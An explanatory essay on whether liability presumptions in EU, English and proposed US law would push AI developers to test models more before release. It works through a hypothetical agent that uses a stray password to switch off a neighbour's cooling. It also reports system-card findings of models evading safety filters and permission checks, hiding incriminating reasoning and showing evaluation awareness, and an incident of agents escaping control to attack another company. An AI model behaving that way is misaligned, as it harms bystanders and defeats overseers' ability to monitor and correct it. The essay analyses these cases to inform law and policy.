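# Do liability presumptions lead AI developers to test more before release?

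## Product liability, burden of proof and pre-deployment testing

Product liability law makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Normally the injured person has to prove the defect and its connection to the harm. A liability presumption shifts part of that burden to the producer. Once the injured person has shown certain basic facts, the court assumes another unless the producer disproves it. The European Union has enacted presumptions that reach AI systems, and legislators elsewhere have drafted their own. One argument for them is that a developer who expects to defend a system in court will test it harder before release. This prediction could be wrong, because the developer might instead write longer reports about the same tests or keep the system off the market.

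In a hypothetical case, a bakery chain that rents space in a shared warehouse asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using whatever accounts and software it can access) to cut the chain's electricity bill. The agent finds an old password for the building's control system and switches off a cooling unit for the weekend. The unit serves the tenant next door, a flower wholesaler, and by Monday $200,000 worth of its flowers have died.

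The wholesaler has no contract with the bakery and has never dealt with the company that trained the agent's model. It sues that company, a frontier developer, which is one of the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. The developer's staff know whether anyone there tested what the model does when it finds a password that nobody meant it to use, but the wholesaler and the bakery don't.

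Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a user telling a model to make money and the model hacking into bank accounts to do it. Something similar happened in July 2026, though during internal testing rather than after a release, when OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that some details remained undisclosed even after the technical reports came out.

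### What the wholesaler has to prove

Under negligence, the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The wholesaler must prove that failure, a loss of a kind the law compensates, and a causal link between the two. Courts rely on external standards to decide what reasonable care was. In the United States, they generally treat a departure from industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. So the wholesaler has a good argument if it can find out that other frontier developers test their agents for unauthorised access and this one did not.

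To prove causation, the wholesaler first has to show that the model switched off the cooling. It also has to show, though this is easy to overlook, that the missing test would have exposed the tendency and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

Under strict liability, a developer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Product cases usually still require a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the law entitles people to expect. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Copies of a released model are identical, so the idea of a manufacturing defect in a single unit is a poor fit, and disputes will mostly concern design and warnings. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to identify a safer alternative that was feasible. For a model, that could mean describing a different training run.

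The wholesaler would first have to overcome other obstacles. According to a 2024 survey of US law by van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view appeared to be that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one. The EU has since extended its product liability law to software, but the law doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a European flower wholesaler would have to rely on negligence or its local equivalent.

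Even if a court orders the developer to hand over everything it has, proof is still hard, because nobody can read a model's reasons from the enormous set of numbers that make it up. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this is an imperfect guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, then the company's most capable released model, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

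Re-enacting the weekend may not help either, because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and the behaviour in question may be rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, and if each run is independent, the wholesaler's expert would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The developer would have needed as many runs before release, but had a much larger budget.

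### Burdens and presumptions

The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court of a fact. In ordinary civil cases in the United States and England, the standard is "more likely than not", and the side that bears the burden loses if the evidence is balanced. If a judge thinks it exactly as likely as not that the developer skipped a test any careful developer would have run, a claimant who bears the burden loses the claim, while a developer who bears it loses that point. The allocation matters most where evidence is thin, and evidence about testing is thin unless the developer chose to create and keep it.

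A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court assumes once a party has shown certain other facts, unless the other side disproves it. The idea goes back at least to the English case of *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street. The man could not say what had gone wrong. The judges held that the fall was itself evidence of negligence, and that the dealer had to show otherwise.

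Presumptions differ in strength. Under a weak one, the developer only has to produce some contrary evidence, and the wholesaler bringing the claim then bears the burden of proof as before. A strong one requires the developer to persuade the court that the presumed fact is untrue. This difference could matter a good deal for testing, since a thin testing record might be enough to rebut a weak presumption.

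They also differ in what the court assumes:

| The court presumes | The wholesaler still has to show | The developer can answer with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault: the developer failed to take reasonable care | The loss, and that the lack of care caused it | Evidence of its conduct: what it tested, what it found, what it did next |
| Defect: the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The loss, and that the defect caused it | Evidence about the model: how often it misbehaves, whether a safer design was feasible |
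| Causation: the fault or defect led to the loss | The fault or defect, and the loss | Another explanation, such as logs showing that a caretaker cut the cooling |

A developer presumed to be at fault can use thorough testing records to show that it took care. If the product is presumed defective, those records help only if the test results are good, because the developer's care is no longer at issue. If causation is presumed, records of what the AI agent did at the time of the harm will usually matter more than pre-release records, unless the presumed link is between a skipped test and the harm.

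Full strict liability goes further than any of these. The developer would pay for whatever harm its model caused, however careful it had been and whether or not the model had a defect. US courts apply a rule of roughly this kind to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are quite hesitant to lengthen the list. Under such a rule, testing pays for itself only by preventing harm. A presumption adds a second return, because the records can win the case. That is the attraction of presumptions as a spur to testing, and also a reason for suspicion: a file can persuade a judge without the tests behind it having been any good. (If rebuttal is impossible in practice, a presumption of defect together with one of causation comes to much the same thing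 as full strict liability.)

Some scholars doubt that AI needs new rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose tort law is ready for AI as it stands, and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents and go out of date. The flour barrel case supports this view, since judges developed its inference of negligence without a statute. However, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose frontier models in 2024. They also note that most viable claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. Judges may well work out suitable rules for AI, but developers would be making release decisions in the meantime.

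### What developers test before release in 2026

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, failures and misuse before release. Developers publicly report this testing mainly in system cards, which they publish with new models and which now run to a hundred pages or more.

Much of the work consists of capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried or if someone asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. In Anthropic's biological tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company had set 0.80 as a notable score. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Specialists also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated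 how much it helped, from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, and applied the protections as if it did.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI used attacker models to generate prompts meant to get past Astra's refusals, and planted malicious instructions in material Astra would read while working. In the tests closest to the wholesaler's case, OpenAI put Astra into realistic browsing and office environments and checked for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to misbehave in these ways. In a simulation built on more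 than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

Lawyers for both the wholesaler and the developer would be eager to get those records. But a few days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the later card, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

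Outside groups do some of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and external evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. OpenAI's testing includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group.

SecureBio, a group that evaluates biological risks, tested one of OpenAI's models shortly before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and filed its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio had found that an early version, running without the separate filters for biological content, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of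 them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The public risk was smaller than the 2.1% suggests, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Supporters of liability hope to see more cases like this, in which an outside test finds a weakness and the developer changes the model before release.

The decision to release is the least transparent part of the process. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what higher number would have triggered its next biological threshold, but judges that most of these decisions turn out well. Even so, a court would find it harder to decide whether a developer took reasonable care when nobody had written down in advance what would count as a bad result.

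Developers can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. When Anthropic launched *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it gave the general public a version that passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Developers can also set conditions on internal use. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff may use Astra-class models, and the evaluation can block that use.

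### How a developer could respond to a presumption

Legal pressure can change how much a developer tests, what it tests for, who does the testing and whether a bad result delays a launch. Anthropic says it may leave out its most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Greater liability for being wrong might change which models it exempts. Much of the most expensive testing concerns mass-casualty weapons, whereas dead flowers are an ordinary commercial loss, and a developer worried about lawsuits might shift effort towards harms that are common and easy to prove. It might also bring in outside testers, whose findings carry more weight and are harder to control. As for delays, SecureBio's dates show that a fix came within a week of the preliminary findings, but not whether OpenAI would have postponed the release if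 the fix had failed.

The question of whether presumptions work then comes down to which of four responses they produce.

- **More testing** is an increase in what goes in: runs, staff hours, computing power, days between the final candidate and the launch.
- **Better testing** is an increase in what comes out. Developers catch a larger share of serious failures before release, and test results change models more often.
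- **Testing on paper** leaves a longer report with more named evaluations and more signatures, while failures after release stay as frequent as before.
- **Fewer releases** includes cancellations and delays, but also partial withholding from a country, a type of customer or a range of topics. Some of this is measurable too. Anthropic put the share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards trigger at under 5% on average.

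A developer could do several of these at once, and it may test less rather than more if it fears that its own records will be used against it. Researchers who count only tests or pages of documentation will also struggle to tell better testing from testing done mainly for the record, because that requires knowing what happened after release.

Measuring the effect of the EU's new presumptions also requires a baseline. The testing in these system cards took place before the presumptions took effect. Anthropic links part of its work to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack without a court ruling. If testing grows once the presumptions apply, some of that growth would have happened without them.

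## How liability presumptions work in current and proposed AI law

The most detailed presumptions that cover AI are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers usually call the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the EU market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Northern Ireland will also write it into law, according to *Product Liability reform*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

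If a member state misses the deadline, someone suing a developer there couldn't invoke the new presumptions directly, because an EU directive binds governments and can't by itself put duties on a private company. The claimant could still ask the judge to interpret existing law in light of the directive.

Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. These include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about three weeks before the cut-off. There is an exception for "substantial modification", which can happen through a software update. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. The updated product then counts as a new one. (How the cut-off applies to a hosted model that new customers join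 every day is less clear.)

### Who can sue under the directive, and for what

Article 4 of the directive defines software as a product. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this includes software used over the internet and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

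The flower wholesaler still can't claim under the directive, because its stock was business property and only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, such as a day's lost sales, and damage to data used for professional purposes. Much of the damage an office agent could do is of these kinds. Any pressure the directive puts on developers to test will therefore come mainly from liability for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and private data.

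The law would cover this case if $5,000 worth of the dead flowers belonged to a couple who had bought them for their wedding and left them in the cold room. The couple could then sue the developer. If another company had built the agent on the developer's model, the model would be a component, and the couple could sue both companies for the full amount. The warehouse's failure to cancel an old password wouldn't reduce what the developer owed them, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's contribution. The developer also couldn't limit its liability to them by contract.

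Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. It will therefore be of little help to a developer to show that the model surprised its own staff. The developer can still try the development risks defence, which covers defects that existing knowledge could not reveal.

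### Disclosure orders

The couple's first step is to ask for documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The couple might present the electricity bill request, the control system's record of the shutdown and an expert's statement that AI agents sometimes use passwords they come across. They could then request the developer's evaluations of unauthorised access, the results for the version the bakery used, and the internal discussion of those results.

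The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the developer to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter a lot when the evidence is a few million lines of test transcripts. Developers can likewise request evidence from claimants. National law still decides how specific a request has to be, what evidence third parties must hand over and what penalties follow a refusal. An outside testing group could therefore have to hand over its own working notes in one country but not in another.

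The order covers existing evidence. A recital extends it to documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has, but nothing in Article 9 requires a developer to run a test it never ran. This is quite a large gap in a rule that might be expected to encourage testing.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant and then lists the conditions under which a court must presume part of the case:

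| Provision | What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of this damage | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
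| Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

**Failure to disclose.** If the developer has test results on found passwords and withholds them, the court presumes that the model was defective. This does little to deter a developer with terrible results, because it would probably lose on defect if it disclosed them, and withholding them keeps them from the next claimant. Any further deterrent has to come from national penalties. The presumption works better on a developer with middling results, which might have won the argument over defect by disclosing them.

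To establish a breach of a safety requirement, the couple would need to show that the model broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this sort of damage. The recitals give the example of a product without the legally required means to log its own operation. The couple would mostly rely on the rule and the product's features. The developer's test records would be relevant only if they showed whether the model met the requirement.

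**Obvious malfunction.** The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody disputes that something was wrong with the bottle. Here the developer would certainly dispute that the model malfunctioned. The bakery asked for a lower electricity bill and got one, and an outsider can't tell from the result whether the model ignored a boundary or reasonably took the password as permission. But if the developer's own test instructions count using a stray password as a failure, it will have trouble persuading a judge that the same act in a warehouse was normal operation.

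Suppose a model switches off someone else's cooling, goods spoil, and the court accepts that the model was defective because it used access nobody had given it. The court may then presume that the defect caused the damage, because spoiled goods are a fairly typical result of switching off cooling. According to the recitals, judges should base this presumption mainly on similar cases, but there are few involving AI agents. Simulations in which the model disabled equipment might fill the gap.

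The provision on excessive difficulty seems to have been written with AI in mind. Courts are to consider the complexity of the technology, such as machine learning, and of the causal link, such as when a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The couple has to argue, but not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. They also don't have to explain the model's characteristics or how those characteristics make their case harder.

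They do have to show that a defect is likely, and test records are most likely to decide the outcome at this step. A test result showing that the model used stray passwords in 40 of 1,000 simulated office tasks would probably be enough. If the developer never tested for this, the couple has only the incident, reports of similar ones and whatever an expert can reproduce. The presumption is therefore least useful against developers that did the least testing, unless the court treats the missing tests as suspicious, which Article 10 does not require.

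How much the excessive-difficulty rule adds depends on the country. German courts ordinarily require proof well above "more likely than not", so lowering the requirement to "likely" is a big change. In Ireland, the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, so if a judge puts the chance of a defect at 60%, the couple wins without any presumption. The rule would make a difference in Ireland only if courts took "likely" to mean less than 50%.

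### What a developer needs to rebut them

Article 10(5) gives the defendant the right to rebut each of these presumptions but doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. National procedural law therefore largely determines whether the presumptions are weak or strong. Under Germany's code of civil procedure, the opponent of a statutory presumption has to prove the contrary, which makes the presumption strong.

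Tens of thousands of realistic runs with hardly any unauthorised access would be strong evidence against a presumed defect. To rebut a presumed causal link, the developer can point to another cause of the harm, such as a power cut.

The developer can also contest whether the conditions for the presumption are met. A clear set of test results makes it harder for the couple to argue that proof is excessively difficult, because they could use those results to prove their case in the ordinary way. This gives developers some reason to keep records that outsiders can understand.

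The same rules apply to updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A frontier developer that changes its model every few weeks has to be ready to defend each version, and testing only at the first launch would leave it exposed to claims over later versions.

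The recitals of the European Union's directive justify the presumptions by the claimant's lack of information and a fair sharing of risk. They don't present the presumptions as a way to increase testing, and the only incentive they mention in explaining them is for defendants to obey disclosure orders. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by December 9, 2030. Its report must cover costs and benefits, a comparison with other OECD countries and the availability of insurance, but it doesn't have to cover whether manufacturers changed their testing.

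### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Its central rule was a presumption of causation. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a legal duty of care meant to protect against the damage in question, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's behaviour, and that this behaviour led to the damage. The court would then presume that the breach caused the behaviour, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption.

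The wholesaler would struggle to prove that link under negligence. Under the 2022 proposal, a developer that had carelessly skipped a test for unauthorised access would have had to show that the test would have made no difference. The wholesaler could have used this rule because the proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of damage that national law compensates. Of all the rules EU legislators have considered for AI, this one would have tied a developer's liability most directly to the tests it skipped.

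For systems outside the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which does not automatically include general-purpose models, the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could order disclosure only for high-risk systems. The claimant still had to establish fault, unless the defendant defied a disclosure order, in which case the court would presume a breach of the duty of care. A developer could have contested fault by arguing that no law required the test it had left out.

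Under the Product Liability Directive, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but only private persons with certain losses can claim. The AI Liability Directive would have complemented it by letting nearly anyone claim if they could identify a breach. Without that directive, a business harmed by an AI agent in the EU depends on the ordinary fault rules of whichever country's law applies.

### The Law Commission's proposal for England and Wales

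Great Britain has kept the older approach. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the claimant has to prove the defect. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, said in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) that it would consider whether the burden on claimants is too heavy. Its reasons were that AI is opaque even to experts and developers, and that a system that acts autonomously and adapts is hard to measure against what people are entitled to expect.

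The usual argument for presumptions, which the EU recitals partly rely on, is that the manufacturer is better informed than the injured person. That argument is harder to make if the developer can't explain why its model used the password either. But the developer can find out more easily than the injured person can, by running the model thousands of times under controlled conditions. That is still a respectable argument for moving the burden, and it relates more closely to testing than the EU's does.

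The Law Commission opened a consultation on October 8, 2026. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals, which include treating software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. For cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", the Commission also provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027, so a presumption of this kind is unlikely to bind developers in England before 2028.

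The rule's effect on developers depends on how courts interpret "exceptional". If courts decided that the opacity of AI makes a case exceptional, nearly every serious claim against a frontier developer would qualify, and the developer would have to plan for the rule at each release. If they limited the rule to cases where evidence has disappeared or experts cannot agree on what happened, a developer could reasonably ignore it.

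A risk-sharing rule lets a claimant recover partial damages when the evidence can't settle whether there was a defect. Under the ordinary rule, a court awards the couple nothing if it finds a defect 40% likely, and the full $5,000 if it finds one 60% likely. In the simplest version of risk-sharing, the award is proportional to the probability, so the couple would get $2,000 in the first case and $3,000 in the second.

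Proportional damages could matter more for testing than the size of each award suggests. If a developer faces a thousand claims for losses of $5,000, each with a 40% chance of involving a real defect, it pays nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, although its model probably caused about 400 of the losses. Under proportional damages it pays $2 million, the total for 400 losses, and better testing that reduced the number of defects would reduce that amount. The weakness is that judges would have to estimate the probability of a defect, relying mainly on the developer's own records.

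In the English case *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that an employer who had negligently exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only partial damages, in proportion to its share of the risk. Within three months Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue, because victims whose other employers had gone out of business could not recover full damages.

The Law Commission says its proposals balance a straightforward route to compensation with legal certainty for businesses. Before the proposals came out in October, the law firm Freshfields warned that strongly pro-claimant reform would burden business and deter investment. The reform would not help the wholesaler, because the Commission proposes to extend cover to property with mixed private and professional use but not to purely commercial stock.

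### Older American inferences

US judges developed two doctrines that have some of the same effects as a statutory presumption. The first is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the Latin name for the inference in the flour barrel case. A jury may infer negligence if that kind of accident ordinarily does not happen without it and the evidence sufficiently rules out other people's conduct as the cause. In most states, the jury may also decline to draw the inference, and the burden of proof stays with the claimant. California instead treats the doctrine as a weak presumption.

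A California case shows how such an inference can lead to testing. In *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand as she put it in a refrigerator. The state's supreme court let her rely on *res ipsa loquitur*. It noted that the glassmaker used an almost infallible industry test for hidden flaws on new bottles, but that the bottler did not repeat the test on the used bottles it refilled. The court added that if testing used bottles was not commercially practicable, the bottler should not reuse them.

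This is close to what supporters of presumptions hope for. The inference forces the producer to explain its testing, and the court makes the producer choose between testing and withdrawing the product. But this depended on a test that nearly always worked. Developers have no comparably reliable test of how an agent behaves in an unfamiliar building, so a judge would find it harder to infer that someone's carelessness caused a failure.

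Under the second doctrine, the malfunction doctrine, a court may infer that a product was defective without proof of the specific defect. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law sets two conditions: the incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have been solely the result of other causes. A new car whose brakes fail on the first drive is an easy case. The wholesaler's case is harder because the agent lowered the bill as instructed, which is much the same problem as under the EU's rule on obvious malfunctions. The developer would also blame the warehouse for the password and the bakery for its careless instructions, and the wholesaler would have to rule these out as the sole cause.

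The malfunction doctrine applies only to products, so a court must first decide whether an AI system is one. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University describes US decisions on digital technology as fragmented. One online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another. Duffourc adds that AI systems exhibit behaviour, whereas ordinary products have fixed conditions, and that the law holds people, but not products, to standards of behaviour. This is a serious problem for any presumption of defect, because the court has to know what a non-defective agent would have done with the password before it can presume that this one was defective.

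### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would change who can recover from AI developers. As their sponsors and reporters have described them, none works through a presumption.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley, a Republican, compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, predicted that the bill would force AI companies to develop products with safety in mind, and the announcement says it would create an incentive to design systems safely "rather than rushing AI systems to market". The announcement mentions no presumption of defect or causation. But classifying AI as a product would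 make it possible to use the malfunction doctrine in states that now refuse to treat software as a product, so the bill might indirectly extend that older inference of defect to AI.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc 2026). That is a form of strict liability, and it would suit the wholesaler, a third party who cannot judge the developer's care. Such a rule would make a presumption of fault unnecessary, and testing would benefit developers mainly by preventing accidents.

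Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is closer to negligence, but it covers only hacking. Judging by the public descriptions, the wholesaler would have to prove that using an old password counts as hacking and that the developer's limits were unreasonable. Tests of the model's hacking skills would be the obvious evidence for either side. A developer worried about this bill would have good reason to expand those tests, but much less reason to examine how its agents handle thermostats.

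### The political debate in autumn 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gave these proposals much of their urgency. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

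The Trump administration also favours liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. This position appeals because developers who must pay for the harm their accidents cause can choose their own precautions, and the government does not have to specify which tests to run.

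Bessent's argument works only if existing law makes the creators pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that it does. In comments that Stanciuc relays from Bloomberg, Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that current law might hold no one liable. The main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should answer for the harm. Bessent's argument seems to need something like a presumption, or Trahan's strict liability, to make the creators liable in such cases. Leaving the law as it stands would keep regulation light, but the wholesaler would still face most of its original problems of proof.

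Washington's sceptics of AI regulation offer liability as a substitute, whereas opponents of new liability rules in Brussels argue that existing regulation makes them unnecessary. When the European Parliament debated AI on October 22, the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on a package that weakened the AI Act and delayed a core part of it, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

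Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison fits the new Product Liability Directive better than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, because from December 9 a private person hurt by newly marketed AI software will have much the same claim as one hurt by a charger. Reviving the withdrawn directive would mainly add claims by businesses and claims for losses that the product rules exclude. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act provides for fines and supervision but gives an injured person no right to damages.

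Stanciuc reports that Van Sparrentak also called for a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. Such an act would reach further than the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive, which concern products a company has placed on the market or put into service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's internal testing, before any release.

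## How shifting the burden of proof changes spending on testing

Economists usually treat accident law as a way of putting a price on carelessness. A company spends money on precautions, which reduce the harm it does, and expects to pay damages for some of the harm that remains. Let x be a developer's spending on tests before release, H(x) the harm to expect from the model after that much testing, and q the chance that an injured person collects damages. The developer then chooses the x that minimises

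x + qH(x).

Society's cost is x + H(x), because somebody suffers the harm whether or not the developer pays for it. If q is 1, the same amount of testing minimizes both the developer's cost and society's. If q is lower, the developer ignores part of the harm and may test too little.

Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of testing, with these results in millions of dollars:

| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Society's total | Developer's total, q = 0.25 | Developer's total, q = 0.8 |
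| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 80 |
| Basic | 10 | 50 | 60 | 22.5 | 50 |
| Thorough | 25 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 41 |

When q is 0.25, the developer chooses basic testing. Thorough testing would cost another $15 million and prevent another $30 million of harm, but it would save the developer only $7.5 million in damages. When q is 0.8, thorough testing saves the developer $24 million, so the developer chooses it. The developer switches to thorough testing at q = 0.5.

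Below that point, a presumption can cost the developer a lot without changing how much it tests. If q rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the expected damages after basic testing rise from $12.5 million to $22.5 million, but basic testing is still the cheapest choice.

The value of q depends on whether injured people find out what happened, sue, win and get paid, and a presumption directly improves only their chance of winning. If half the victims sue and half of those win, q is 0.25. A presumption that made all of those suits succeed would raise q only to 0.5, where the developer has no preference between basic and thorough testing. For the developer to prefer thorough testing, more victims would also have to sue, which better odds would presumably encourage.

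If the release is worth only $40 million to the developer before it pays for testing and damages, the developer withholds the model at a q of 0.8, because even the cheapest option costs $41 million. It tests thoroughly and releases the model only if q is between 0.5 and 0.75. Thorough testing and the remaining harm cost society $45 million, so withholding is a loss to society only if users would gain more than $5 million beyond what they pay for the model. If they would gain $20 million, society loses $15 million when the developer withholds it.

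The number of users also matters, because a developer pays for most testing once per model, while harm grows with use. With twice as many users and twice the harm at each level of testing, the developer switches to thorough testing at q = 0.25. With half as many users and half the harm, it would never strictly prefer thorough testing, even if it were certain to pay for all the harm. The same presumption could therefore change how much the largest developers test without affecting smaller ones.

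### Negligence, strict liability and the number of releases

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully people act from how much they do. One of his examples is taxi drivers who sometimes hit pedestrians. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident, so they drive carefully and raise fares to cover the accidents that care can't prevent. Passengers then take fewer rides, which brings the amount of driving to the right level. Under negligence, drivers are also careful, but careful drivers don't pay for accidents, so fares don't cover the remaining ones and people take too many rides.

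Suppose claimants always collect when the law entitles them to. Thorough testing minimises the total cost to society, so a court that applied negligence perfectly would treat it as reasonable care. A developer that tested thoroughly would pay $25 million for the tests and no damages. Under the kind of strict liability Shavell had in mind, which requires no proof of a defect, it would do the same tests but pay $45 million for tests and damages together. The release worth $40 million to the developer therefore goes ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. If nobody else gains from the release, it leaves society $5 million worse off.

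Shavell's remedy under negligence is for courts to demand somewhat more care than a comparison of costs alone would justify, because this also makes the activity less attractive. For AI, this would mean deliberately setting the legal standard for testing slightly too high to reduce the number of releases.

Negligence encourages testing more than strict liability does when claimants often fail to collect. Under negligence, a developer that tests thoroughly pays $25 million, and one that does only basic testing pays $10 million plus q times $50 million. Thorough testing is cheaper once q passes 0.3, compared with 0.5 under strict liability. The threshold is lower because thorough testing eliminates damages under negligence but only reduces them under strict liability. The EU's product rules fall between the two, since a developer whose model is not defective also owes no damages.

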